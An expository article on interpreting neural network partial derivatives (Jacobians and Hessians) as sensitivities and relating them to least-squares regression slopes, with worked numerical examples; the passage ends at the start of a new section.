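# Reading neural network Jacobians as sensitivities, and their relation to linear regression coefficients

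## What does it mean to read a network's derivatives as regression coefficients?

A linear regression describes how an outcome depends on several inputs by giving each input one number, its slope. A neural network fitted to the same data often predicts better, but it has no such list of slopes because its parameters are inside layers of nonlinear functions. Its partial derivatives can be used instead. The derivative of the network's output with respect to one input is the rate at which the prediction changes as that input changes, with the other inputs held fixed. In a linear model this rate is the slope, but in a network it usually differs from one input point to the next, which causes most of the difficulty in the comparison.

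### A slope in a linear regression

McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, fit a linear regression to 1,338 American health insurance records. The outcome is a year's medical charges, in thousands of dollars. For a woman who does not smoke, has no dependants on her plan and lives in the north-east, their fitted rule leaves two inputs, age and body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height):

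charges = −11.939 + 0.257 × age + 0.339 × BMI

At age 40 and a BMI of 30 the prediction is 8.511, or $8,511. At 41, with the same BMI, it is $8,768. The difference of $257 is the slope for age, and it would be the same at any other starting age or BMI.

Such slopes normally come from ordinary least squares (OLS), which chooses the intercept and slopes to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed outcomes. The coefficient OLS gives an input, called a least-squares slope, describes averages. The statistics chapter *Interpreting Regressors* points out that if two actual people differ by one unit in one input and match on all the others, their outcomes will almost certainly not differ by exactly the coefficient.

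Differentiation recovers the same numbers. Write the model as ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where ŷ is the prediction. If only x₁ moves, the terms β₀ and β₂x₂ stay put, so

∂ŷ/∂x₁ = β₁

at every point. This looks like a long way round to a number already in the table, but it earns its keep as soon as the model bends. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, note that even a linear regression can have a curved prediction function if the analyst includes powers of an input. Add a term β₃ × age² to the insurance model and the slope for age becomes β₁ + 2β₃ × age. No single coefficient is now the effect of age, while the derivative still is.

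Statisticians therefore took derivatives of fitted models that were not neural networks. The documentation of marginaleffects, a statistical software package, defines slopes as partial derivatives of the outcome equation and notes that econometricians usually call them "marginal effects". *Models as Prediction Machines*, a paper for psychologists, similarly recommends that analysts use a model's predictions to answer their questions, because reading coefficients directly works for simple linear models but becomes hard with interactions or nonlinear terms.

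### The same derivative in a network

A feedforward network is a function built by alternating weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, with no loops. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. A deep network has several layers of hidden units, one after another. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the prediction error.

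Many neural network terms are other names for regression concepts. In *Neural Networks as Linear Regression*, an introduction for statisticians, Loe, Murray and Wu (2026) match weights to slopes, biases to intercepts, model inputs to covariates, and activation functions to inverse link functions, which turn a regression's weighted sum into a predicted outcome. A network with one node and no nonlinearity is a linear regression.

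A weight should not be read as a slope much beyond that one-node case. McInerney and Burke also fit a network with two hidden units to the insurance data. BMI enters it through two weights, 0.02 and 3.49, and neither is the change in charges per BMI point. Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves every weight but leaves every prediction the same. Loe and colleagues point out that in larger networks, different sets of parameters may give the same predictions. A derivative with respect to an input avoids this problem because it depends only on the function that the network computes.

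The Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, evaluated at one input point. For a network with eight inputs and one output, it is a single row of eight numbers. A sensitivity is one entry of the Jacobian. It measures the change in an output per unit of a very small change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) writes the sensitivity of output k to input i at data point xₙ as ∂yₖ/∂xᵢ (xₙ). The notation includes xₙ because a network's derivatives can vary from point to point, whereas those of a linear regression are the same everywhere.

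A network with one hidden unit is enough to see why. Take

ŷ = 2 tanh(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂)

The derivative of tanh(u) is 1 − tanh²(u), so the sensitivity to x₁ is 2 × 0.5 × (1 − tanh²(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂)), or simply 1 − tanh²(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂). (Larger networks need the same rule applied layer by layer.) Three input points give quite different values:

| x₁ | x₂ | Sensitivity to x₁ | Actual change in ŷ when x₁ rises by 1 |
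|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The sensitivity behaves like a varying coefficient, which is a coefficient that depends on the input. Between the last two rows, only x₂ changes, yet the sensitivity to x₁ drops by a factor of about six. Statisticians call this an interaction effect.

The last column of the table shows why the phrase "per unit" can mislead when applied to a network's derivatives. A regression slope is both the rate of change at a point and the change over a full unit, because the two are equal on a straight line, but they can differ on a curve. At the point (2, 0), the sensitivity overstates the effect of a one-unit step by almost half. Scholbeck and colleagues consider this reason enough to replace derivatives with the forward difference, which is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it. In one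 of their illustrations, following the tangent for a full unit gives an error almost as large as the true change in the prediction.

A forward difference is clearly the right choice for some inputs. Smoking status takes only the values 0 and 1, so a very small increase has no meaning, and the difference between the two predictions is the quantity of interest. For continuous inputs the choice is less obvious. A forward difference requires the analyst to pick a step size, and a large step can land in a region where the model had no training data, a risk that Scholbeck and colleagues themselves discuss. McInerney and Burke use forward differences and plot the change in the average prediction for a chosen step. In their network, the effect of age grows up to about 45 and then shrinks, whereas the linear model has one constant effect. The derivative needs no step, which makes it more natural to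 compare with a least-squares slope. But it is a rate at a point, and should not be quoted as a forecast of the change from a whole extra unit.

### Units and standardised inputs

Sensitivities depend on the units of the data, as coefficients do. If the slope for weight is 0.5 when weight is measured in kilograms, it is 0.0005 when weight is measured in grams, even though the relationship is the same. So the input with the larger slope is not necessarily the more important one. *Interpreting Regressors* gives the example of one input in miles and another in volts, where comparing the coefficients may make no sense.

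The usual remedy is to standardise: subtract an input's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that one unit becomes one standard deviation. Many analysts do this to networks anyway, because training runs more smoothly. McInerney and Burke standardise their numeric inputs and the outcome for that reason, then convert back to years and dollars before they plot any effects. The conversion is one line of calculus. If sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of the input and the outcome, then

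sensitivity in original units = (s_y / sₓ) × sensitivity in standardised units

Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 14 years and charges have a standard deviation of $12,000. The slope of 0.257 thousand dollars per year of age then becomes 0.257 × 14 / 12, or about 0.30 standard deviations of charges per standard deviation of age. Forgetting this factor can easily make a network and a regression seem to disagree when they don't.

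Standardising makes it possible to rank inputs, but the standardised slope depends on how widely the input varies in the sample. Age could have the same dollars-per-year slope in a survey of people aged 20 to 80 as in a survey of people aged 40 to 50, yet rank very differently among the inputs in the two surveys.

### Classifiers and the log-odds

When the outcome is a yes or a no, the model predicts a probability p, and the analyst must decide which quantity to differentiate. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for this case, makes the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a linear function of the inputs, rather than p itself (see the chapter *Logistic Regression*). A logistic coefficient is therefore the derivative of the log-odds, and Scholbeck and colleagues warn that it cannot be read as a direct effect on the predicted risk.

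For an input with coefficient a, the derivative of the probability is a × p × (1 − p). Skeptric's *Calculus of the Inverse Logit Function* derives this formula and its maximum, a/4, at p = 1/2. With a = 0.8, the probability changes at a rate of 0.2 per unit when p is 0.5, 0.072 when p is 0.9, and about 0.008 when p is 0.99. So an analyst who compares the derivative of a network's output probability with a logistic coefficient will see a mismatch that varies with p, even if the network has reproduced the logistic regression perfectly. The analyst can make a valid comparison by differentiating the network's log-odds, which in a two-class network is normally the weighted sum just before the final activation.

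With more than two classes, the final step is usually a softmax, a function that turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers who study how to explain classifiers disagree about whether to take derivatives of the scores or of the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours the probabilities, arguing that their derivatives channel the input's impact on a class through that class's output alone. It also argues that anyone who treats the raw scores as the intended output should train the network on a loss written in terms of those scores.

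That objection matters little for the comparison with regression, because logistic regression is also fitted through its predicted probabilities, and its coefficients are still on the log-odds scale. Raw scores do complicate the comparison, though. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the derivative of a single score is partly arbitrary. The difference between two classes' scores is unaffected by such a shift. It equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and its derivative corresponds to a coefficient in a logistic regression with several classes.

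### The model's slope, the true slope and the causal effect

A derivative of a fitted model describes that model, even when the units and output are right. Readers often want to learn a fact about the world from it, and they might have either of two different facts in mind.

An analyst can distinguish them in a simulation, where they know the data-generating process, the rule that produced the data. Let Z be the severity of an illness, X a blood marker that rises with it, and Y the cost of treatment. X is Z plus random noise, and Y is 2Z plus a little noise of its own. Z and the noise in X are both normally distributed with variance 1. The data include only X and Y.

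The average of Y among patients with a given X is exactly X, so the slope of the true relationship between them is 1 (the covariance of X and Y, which is 2, divided by the variance of X, which is also 2). A regression model fitted to 500 simulated patients might have a slope of 0.97 or 1.04 because of sampling variation. The causal effect of X on Y is zero because X does not appear in the rule that produces Y. A drug that lowered the marker without affecting the illness would not change Y.

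A well-trained network in place of the regression would have a sensitivity close to 1 at typical values of X. That would describe the relationship correctly but be useless for predicting the drug's effect, and more data would not help. Adding Z as a second input would help, because the slope for X would then fall to about zero and the slope for Z would be about 2. "The others held fixed" covers only the inputs that the model has, so even the true slope depends on which inputs are included.

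The same caution applies to the insurance records. The $339 per BMI point is a comparison between people who differ in BMI but match on the other recorded inputs. It is not an estimate of what anyone would save by losing weight, and neither is the derivative of a network used in place of the regression.

### Where the reading came from

Partial derivatives of networks are an old tool, and the people who first used them were mostly not looking for regression coefficients. *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, 1995), which later authors often cite as a starting point, describes the Jacobian as the sensitivity of the outputs to small input changes. It cites an earlier paper by Fu and Chen (1993) on sensitivity analysis for network inputs, and *NeuralSens* (2020) cites 1994 work by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete.

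Dimopoulos and colleagues wanted to know which of several trained networks would do best on new data. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to approximate two simple curves, with and without noise, repeating each task 50 times from random starting weights. Then they compared measures of sensitivity with the error on validation data. The correlation between that error and an index combining first and second derivatives ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, so less sensitive networks tended to generalise better. They treated a large derivative as a symptom of overfitting rather than as the effect of an input.

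Dixon and Polson (2019, revised 2020) make this reading explicit in *Deep Fundamental Factor Models*. They work in finance, where analysts explain stock returns by company characteristics and are used to seeing a coefficient for each. They call the derivatives "model sensitivities" and describe the method as "directly consistent with how coefficients are interpreted in linear regression". They also present it as extending the 1995 approach to deep networks with interaction terms. The claim about depth is slightly overstated, since the 1995 paper already gives the Jacobian for any number of layers, although its experiments used only one hidden layer. The pairwise interaction terms and the explicit link to regression are new. Dixon and Polson explicitly set aside the problem of causation.

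They also proposed a control experiment. The researcher simulates data from a linear rule, so that the correct coefficients are known, then fits both OLS and a network and checks whether the network's sensitivities match the OLS slopes. They argue that practitioners thinking of replacing a linear model need some assurance that the network can at least reproduce it when the linear model is correct. If the network fails this test, there is a problem with its training or design. Passing shows that it can recover a straight line, which is much easier than getting the slopes of a curve right.

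## How are the derivatives computed, and when do they equal the least-squares slopes?

Dixon and Polson's control experiment compares a network's sensitivities with least-squares slopes. The chain rule gives the sensitivities of any feedforward network. A nonlinear network's sensitivities may not equal the least-squares slopes, and even a linear network's can differ from them depending on how it is trained.

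### From weights to sensitivities

Let W(ℓ) be the matrix of weights into layer ℓ, b(ℓ) the constants (biases) of that layer, and σ the activation function. The bracketed numbers are layer labels. Starting from h(0) = x, each hidden layer computes

z(ℓ) = W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ), then h(ℓ) = σ(z(ℓ))

and the output is ŷ = W(L) h(L−1) + b(L).

Now move the input by a very small amount δx. The first layer's weighted sums move by W(1) δx. Each hidden unit multiplies its own change by the slope of the activation function at its current weighted sum, σ′(z). These slopes go into a diagonal matrix D(1), with zeros everywhere off the diagonal because a unit's weighted sum has no effect on its neighbours in the same layer. The hidden values therefore move by D(1) W(1) δx, which is the change that enters the next layer. Repeating the step up to the output gives the Jacobian:

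J = W(L) D(L−1) W(L−1) ⋯ D(1) W(1)

The biases don't appear in the formula, but they still affect J because they help determine where each unit sits on its activation curve. The weight matrices are fixed after training, so all the variation in J from one input to another comes from the D matrices, as Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) point out in *RecurJac*.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, works through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. At x = 0.5, the two units of the first layer have sensitivities of 0.740 and −0.238 to the input. The first unit of the second layer has weights 0.8 and −0.4, so its weighted sum has a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.740 + (−0.4) × (−0.238), or 0.687. Multiplying this by the unit's activation slope at that point, about 0.68, gives a sensitivity of 0.464. The second unit's sensitivity is 0.073. With output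 weights of 1.1 and −0.7, the final weighted sum has a sensitivity of 1.1 × 0.464 − 0.7 × 0.073, or about 0.46. Moon's network also applies an activation function to the output, which adds one more slope matrix, D(L), at the left of the product. A classifier's final activation also adds this matrix when the analyst differentiates probabilities.

Moon stresses that the order of the matrices is crucial. *NeuralSens* writes the product in reverse, from the first layer to the last, because it treats inputs as rows instead of columns, but the derivatives have the same values.

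### A network with two hidden units

The example for most of what follows is

f = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

The first hidden unit has input weights (1, 1) and output weight 2. The second has input weights (1, −1) and output weight 1. If d₁ and d₂ are the two activation slopes, the formula gives

J = (2d₁ + d₂, 2d₁ − d₂)

where d₁ = 1 − tanh²(x₁ + x₂) and d₂ = 1 − tanh²(x₁ − x₂).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | d₁ | d₂ | Sensitivity to x₁ | Sensitivity to x₂ |
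|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.42 | 1 | 1.84 | −0.16 |

At (1, 0) both units have flattened by the same amount, so both sensitivities shrink by the same factor. At (0.5, 0.5) only the first unit has flattened, and the second is at its steepest. Increasing x₂ now lowers the output through the second unit slightly more than it raises it through the first, so the sensitivity to x₂ has changed from positive to negative.

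It is worth checking such a number without any calculus, because a sign error in a hand-written derivative is easy to make. The central finite difference moves the input a little both ways and divides the change in the output by the distance between the two points. With a step of h = 0.01 around (0.5, 0.5):

f(0.5, 0.51) = 1.521524
f(0.5, 0.49) = 1.524724
difference / 0.02 = −0.1600

The exact derivative is −0.16005. A one-sided difference with the same step, which compares f(0.5, 0.51) with f(0.5, 0.5), gives −0.1664, over a hundred times further off than the central difference. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that the central difference is more accurate because the leading errors on the two sides cancel, leaving an error proportional to h². Raising h from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the central estimate to −0.1547 and makes its error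 about a hundred times larger.

Shrinking h further eventually stops helping. Many networks store numbers in single precision, where neighbouring numbers around 1.5 are about 0.00000012 apart. With h = 0.000001, the true difference between the two outputs is 0.00000032, less than three of those gaps. The estimated slope can only be a multiple of about 0.06, such as −0.12 or −0.18. Baydin and colleagues describe this as a conflict between truncation error, which falls as h shrinks, and rounding error, which rises. Finite differences with a moderate step are therefore good for spot checks but poor for computing thousands of sensitivities.

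### Automatic differentiation and its cost

Software normally uses automatic differentiation instead. It breaks the network's calculation into elementary operations with known derivatives, and combines the numerical values of those derivatives by the chain rule as it runs. It uses no step size, so the result is accurate to the precision of the machine's arithmetic. It also avoids writing out a symbolic formula for the derivative, which Baydin and colleagues show can grow exponentially because shared parts are repeated.

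The calculation can run in either direction. Forward mode picks one input and carries its derivative along with the ordinary calculation. For x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), the two weighted sums change at rates 1 and −1, the two hidden values at 0.42 and −1, and the output at 2 × 0.42 − 1 = −0.16. Getting the sensitivity to x₁ takes another pass. Reverse mode runs the network once, stores the intermediate values, and works back from the output:

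| Quantity | Value on the way forward | Derivative of f with respect to it, on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 1.523 | 1 |
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.762 | 2 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum 1 | 1 | 2 × 0.42 = 0.84 |
| Weighted sum 2 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.84 + 1 = 1.84 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.84 − 1 = −0.16 |

One backward pass produced both sensitivities, and it would also produce all thousand for a network with a thousand inputs. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, state that computing an output and all its derivatives often takes no more than about five times the computation of the output alone, however many inputs there are. For an image of 784 pixels, central differences would need 1,568 runs of the network. Forward mode would need 784 passes, because each pass yields one column of the Jacobian (*The Elements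 of Differentiable Programming*, 2024).

Reverse mode's speed requires more memory, because it has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass uses them, whereas forward mode can discard each layer's values as it goes. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) also notes that backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, is a special case of reverse mode. With several outputs, reverse mode needs one backward pass for each, so forward mode takes less computation when outputs far outnumber inputs.

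A sensitivity is a derivative of the prediction, but the backward pass used in training differentiates the prediction error, so it is easy to differentiate the wrong quantity. If the error for one observation is ½(ŷ − y)², its derivative with respect to the inputs is (ŷ − y) × J, which has the wrong size and, when the prediction is too low, the wrong sign.

### The range of a sensitivity

In a network with one hidden layer, the trained weights alone limit how large a sensitivity can become. Take one input and one output, and let c_k be the product of the two weights on the path through hidden unit k. Then

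J = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ⋯ + cₙdₙ

For tanh and ReLU every slope d_k lies between 0 and 1. The sum is smallest if the units with negative c_k have slope 1 and the others slope 0, and largest in the opposite case. So

sum of the negative c_k ≤ J ≤ sum of the positive c_k

In the example, the products for x₁ are 2 and 1, which gives a range from 0 to 3. For x₂ they are 2 and −1, which gives a range from −1 to 2.

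The 2019 draft by Dixon and Polson gives a narrower range, which is wrong. It multiplies the weight matrices first, which amounts to adding up all the c_k, and then lets J lie anywhere between 0 and that total. For x₂ the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the draft's range is 0 to 1. But the sensitivity is −0.16 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.93 at (1, −1), where the second unit is almost flat. The draft's range fails because it cancels positive and negative paths before applying the activation slopes, which can shrink one path to almost nothing and leave the other uncancelled. If all the c_k have the same sign, the two ranges agree, which may be why the mistake is hard to notice. An analyst who trusted the draft's range would wrongly conclude that raising x₂ never lowers the prediction. The corresponding passage of the 2020 revision omits the range.

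Zhang and colleagues derive the correct version in a more general form, where each slope has its own lower and upper limit. This gives tighter bounds when the inputs are restricted. If x₁ and x₂ both stay between −0.5 and 0.5, each weighted sum stays between −1 and 1, and each slope between 0.42 and 1. The sensitivity to x₁ must then lie between 1.26 and 3, so it is positive for all these inputs. Its true minimum is 1.84, at a corner of the input square. The lower bound is below this because it assumes both units can have their smallest slope at the same point, which never happens in the square.

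The same reasoning remains valid when applied layer by layer to a deep network, but the ranges soon become too wide to be useful. The RecurJac algorithm narrows them by using results already computed for other layers. Each narrower range is guaranteed to contain the derivative's true values, but it may be wider than the exact range. The simple rule about negative and positive c_k does not hold for some newer activation functions, such as GELU, because their slopes dip below 0 and rise above 1.

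### When the weights are the least-squares slopes

Without hidden layers, the formula for J reduces to a single matrix, J = W(1). For one output, the model is ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + ⋯ + wₚxₚ, and its sensitivities are its weights. We still need to show that training gives these weights their OLS values.

Put the inputs in a matrix X with one row per observation and a column of ones for the intercept, and the outcomes in a vector y. Let β hold the intercept and the weights. Training on squared error minimises

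(1/2n) ‖y − Xβ‖²

whose derivative with respect to β is Xᵀ(Xβ − y)/n. Setting it to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXβ = Xᵀy. If X has full rank, meaning that no column is an exact combination of the others, then XᵀX has an inverse and the equations have one solution:

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

That is the OLS formula. The squared error is convex with a single minimum, so gradient descent with a small enough step converges to it from any starting weights. This holds even if the true relationship is not linear, so a linear network trained on curved data will reproduce the OLS slopes of that data.

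The derivatives of a network with the same form as a linear regression equal the least-squares slopes only once training has converged. Dixon and Polson fitted such a network to 400 simulated observations by stochastic gradient descent and obtained slopes of 1.0184 and 1.0214. A matrix solver gave 1.0154 and 1.018 on the same data, so the gap of about 0.003 comes only from the optimiser.

Gaps can be much larger when inputs are correlated. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) gives the exact path of gradient descent on this problem. Along each independent direction of variation in the inputs, one step multiplies the remaining distance to the OLS solution by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the amount of variation in that direction (an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n). Gradient descent therefore approaches the OLS solution slowly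 along directions in which the data hardly vary.

Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and their OLS slopes are 2 and 0. The inputs vary a great deal together (λ = 1.9) and very little apart (λ = 0.1). Starting from zero with η = 0.5, the weights move as follows:

| Steps | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Squared gap to the OLS predictions, as a share of their variance |
|---|---|---|---|
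| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.01 | below 0.001% |

After ten steps the predictions have nearly converged, but the slope for one input is still 0.60 when it should be zero. Anyone who monitors only the prediction error would probably stop too soon.

Analysts also stop training early on purpose, to improve prediction on new data. Loe and colleagues describe the usual rule, called early stopping, which halts training once the error on validation data has risen for a set number of rounds in a row, traditionally 5 to 10. This often improves prediction, but the slopes at that point are not OLS slopes, so the control experiment needs to be run without early stopping.

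### Penalties and missing information

A weight penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training error. With no hidden layer this is ridge regression, and the solution becomes (XᵀX + nμI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where μ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Like early stopping, the penalty shrinks the coefficients most along the directions in which the data vary least. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, stopping at time t gives coefficients whose expected squared error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with a penalty of 1/t. In the example above, ten steps of size 0.5 correspond to t = 5 and a penalty of 0.2, for which ridge gives similarly distorted slopes of 1.24 and 0.57, compared with 1.40 and 0.60 from gradient descent.

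The data lack full rank when there are more coefficients than observations, or when one input duplicates another. OLS then has no unique solution to compare with the network's derivatives. Suppose there is a single observation with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5, and no intercept. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. From a start of (3, 0) it ends at (3.4, 0.8), because nothing in the data moves the weights along the line of perfect fits. Sonthalia and colleagues' formula covers both cases, since it shows that training does not change the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the observed inputs. Two analysts could therefore train the same network on the same data to zero error from different starting weights and report different sensitivities.

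### Linear networks with hidden layers

If every activation function is the identity, σ(z) = z, then each D is an identity matrix and

J = W(L) W(L−1) ⋯ W(1)

The network is still linear, however deep it is. Its individual weights are still not unique, but the product of its weight matrices can serve as the regression coefficients. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017) show in *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* that this product equals the OLS solution at the lowest training error, provided the data have full rank and no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

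The error surface is no longer bowl-shaped, because the weights now multiply one another. Even so, every point where training could come to rest is either a global minimum or a saddle point, a flat spot from which the error still falls in some direction. Yun and colleagues also give a test that tells the two apart. For a network with a single output, if training has come to rest and the product of the weight matrices is not zero, that product is the OLS solution. Starting with all weights at zero is harmless in an ordinary regression, but here, if two or more layers of weights are zero, every derivative of the error is zero and gradient descent never moves.

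When there are several outputs, a narrow layer can make a linear network's slopes differ from the OLS slopes. Suppose two uncorrelated, standardised inputs have OLS slopes of 2 and 1 for one outcome, and 1 and 2 for another. A linear network with one hidden unit has to pass everything through a single number. Yun and colleagues' formula for this case projects the OLS solution onto the direction in which the fitted outcomes vary most, which here is the two outcomes rising together. All four slopes become 1.5, so they no longer distinguish the two inputs, even with perfect training and no penalty. This cannot happen with one output, because one hidden unit is enough to carry one weighted sum.

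Penalties also act differently once there is a hidden layer. For one input with variance 1 and an OLS slope of 0.5, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.2 on the squared weight (added to the mean squared error) shrinks the slope to 0.5 / 1.2, or about 0.42. If the input instead passes through one linear hidden unit, the slope is the product of two weights, and applying the same penalty to each gives a best slope of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This slope is exactly zero at a penalty of 0.5 or more, while ridge at 0.5 still gives 0.33. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) proves more generally that, with one hidden layer, the unique best solution has every weight at zero if the penalties are strong enough relative to the covariance between inputs and outcome. An analyst who finds a sensitivity of zero in a penalised network should therefore try a weaker penalty before concluding that the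 input is irrelevant.

### Straight lines from nonlinear units

Most networks in use have nonlinear activation functions. Dixon and Polson correctly argue that an analyst doesn't have to switch these off for a network to produce a linear output, though how closely the network can match a line depends on the activation function.

Near zero, tanh(u) is almost equal to u. A small input weight can keep a hidden unit in that region, and a large output weight can then restore the scale. The function 10 tanh(0.1x) has a slope of 1 at x = 0, 0.99 at x = 1 and 0.92 at x = 3. With an input weight of 0.01 and an output weight of 100, the slope at x = 3 is 0.999. The unit can match a straight line as closely as the analyst likes over any limited range of inputs, but never exactly, and the curve always flattens far enough from zero.

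ReLU can do it exactly:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first term is zero when x is negative. Replacing x with the weighted sum β₁x₁ + ⋯ + βₚxₚ shows that two ReLU units and an output bias can reproduce any linear regression at every input.

Such weights exist, but training may not produce them. A nonlinear network can usually fit a noisy sample with less error than the OLS line by bending towards individual observations. Its sensitivities then scatter around the OLS slopes, even if the true relationship is linear.

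Kakade and Lee point out that the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch return a slope of 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, although the function equals x and its slope is 1. ReLU has a corner at zero and no derivative there, so the libraries must assign a value. They use 0, which makes both terms contribute nothing to the slope. Using ½ would fix this case, but Kakade and Lee construct another way of writing x for which ½ also fails, and they conclude that no single value works in every case.

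With continuous data and exact arithmetic, an input practically never lands exactly on a corner, but computer rounding can put it there. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) describes two networks with identical starting weights, trained in single precision on images of handwritten digits, one with a slope of 0 at the corner and the other with a slope of 1. Their weights stayed identical up to about the 65th training step and then suddenly diverged, so some unit must have hit zero exactly. For sensitivities, the most likely problem is an all-zero input, such as a blank image, in a network whose biases are also zero. Every first-layer unit then sits on its corner, and the libraries return a sensitivity of zero for every input variable.

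Dixon and Polson go further and say their approach cannot be used with ReLU at all, because the function is not continuously differentiable. That seems too strict for first derivatives, because the sensitivity exists everywhere except at the corners and is constant within each region between them. Their objection is much stronger for second derivatives.

### Interactions and the Hessian

In a regression, an analyst who suspects that the effect of one input depends on another adds a product term:

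ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

The slope for x₁ is now β₁ + β₃x₂, and differentiating it with respect to x₂ gives β₃. This mixed second derivative is the interaction effect. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of an output. Its off-diagonal entries are the interaction effects, and its diagonal entries give the curvature in each input.

A network needs no product term, because its activation functions create interactions by themselves. For one hidden layer, the interaction between inputs i and j is a sum over the hidden units:

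∂²ŷ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₖ vₖ σ″(zₖ) wₖᵢ wₖⱼ

Here vₖ is the output weight of unit k, wₖᵢ and wₖⱼ are its weights on inputs i and j, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. For tanh, σ″(u) = −2 tanh(u)(1 − tanh²(u)). In the two-unit example, the formula gives 0 at (0, 0), −0.64 at (1, 0) and −1.28 at (0.5, 0.5), so near (0.5, 0.5) the sensitivity to x₂ falls at a rate of 1.28 per unit increase in x₁.

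At (−0.5, −0.5) the interaction is +1.28. The example is antisymmetric (changing the sign of both inputs changes the sign of the output), so the positive and negative interactions average to zero when the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero. A regression with a product term would also give that term a coefficient of zero. Evaluating the Hessian at individual points reveals these interactions.

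Deeper networks add one such contribution for each hidden layer. With two hidden layers, and w(1)ᵢ for the column of first-layer weights on input i, the interaction is

W(3) [∂D(2)/∂xⱼ] W(2) D(1) w(1)ᵢ + W(3) D(2) W(2) [∂D(1)/∂xⱼ] w(1)ᵢ

This follows from the general formula in the 2019 draft. The draft's version for two hidden layers moves W(2) to the left of the second layer's slopes, which generally changes the result, so the general formula is the safer starting point for coding it by hand. Automatic differentiation avoids the problem by differentiating the gradient. This takes roughly one gradient calculation per input, according to *Hessian-informed, Coordinate Friendly Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Linear Time* (2026), so a model with 50 inputs needs about 50 times the computation of a single set of sensitivities.

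With ReLU the calculation runs without complaint and returns zeros. The slope of ReLU is 0 on one side of the corner and 1 on the other, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner itself. Put ReLU in place of tanh in the example:

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (0.5, 1), only the first unit is on, and the sensitivity to x₂ is 2. At (1.5, 1), both units are on, and the sensitivity is 1. Raising x₁ has changed the effect of x₂, yet the Hessian is zero at both points. The change happens at x₁ = 1, where the second unit switches on.

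The second derivative at a corner is a delta function, a spike with no width whose area equals the size of the jump in slope. Automatic differentiation omits this spike, as *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows by comparing derivatives worked out by hand with those from software. The omission harms networks trained to satisfy differential equations, because their training signal depends on the missing spikes. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, removed the resulting faulty solution.

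Dixon and Polson use tanh and advise against ReLU, partly because ReLU hides interaction terms and partly because its sensitivities spread too widely. Another option is a smoothed ReLU, (1/t) ln(1 + e^(tx)), which approaches ReLU as t grows. Its second derivative is t/4 at x = 0, where ReLU has its corner. When t is large, the second derivative has a tall, narrow spike there, so an average interaction would depend on the few observations near a corner. An analyst with a trained ReLU network can instead compare sensitivities a realistic step apart, as with the 2 and the 1 above, but the size of that interaction depends on the step.

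## Can a network be written exactly as a linear formula whose coefficients change with the input?

In a linear regression, a slope is the rate at which the prediction changes with an input, and multiplying the slope by that input gives the amount the input adds to the prediction. On a curve, the rate of change is generally not the number to multiply the input by to get that amount.

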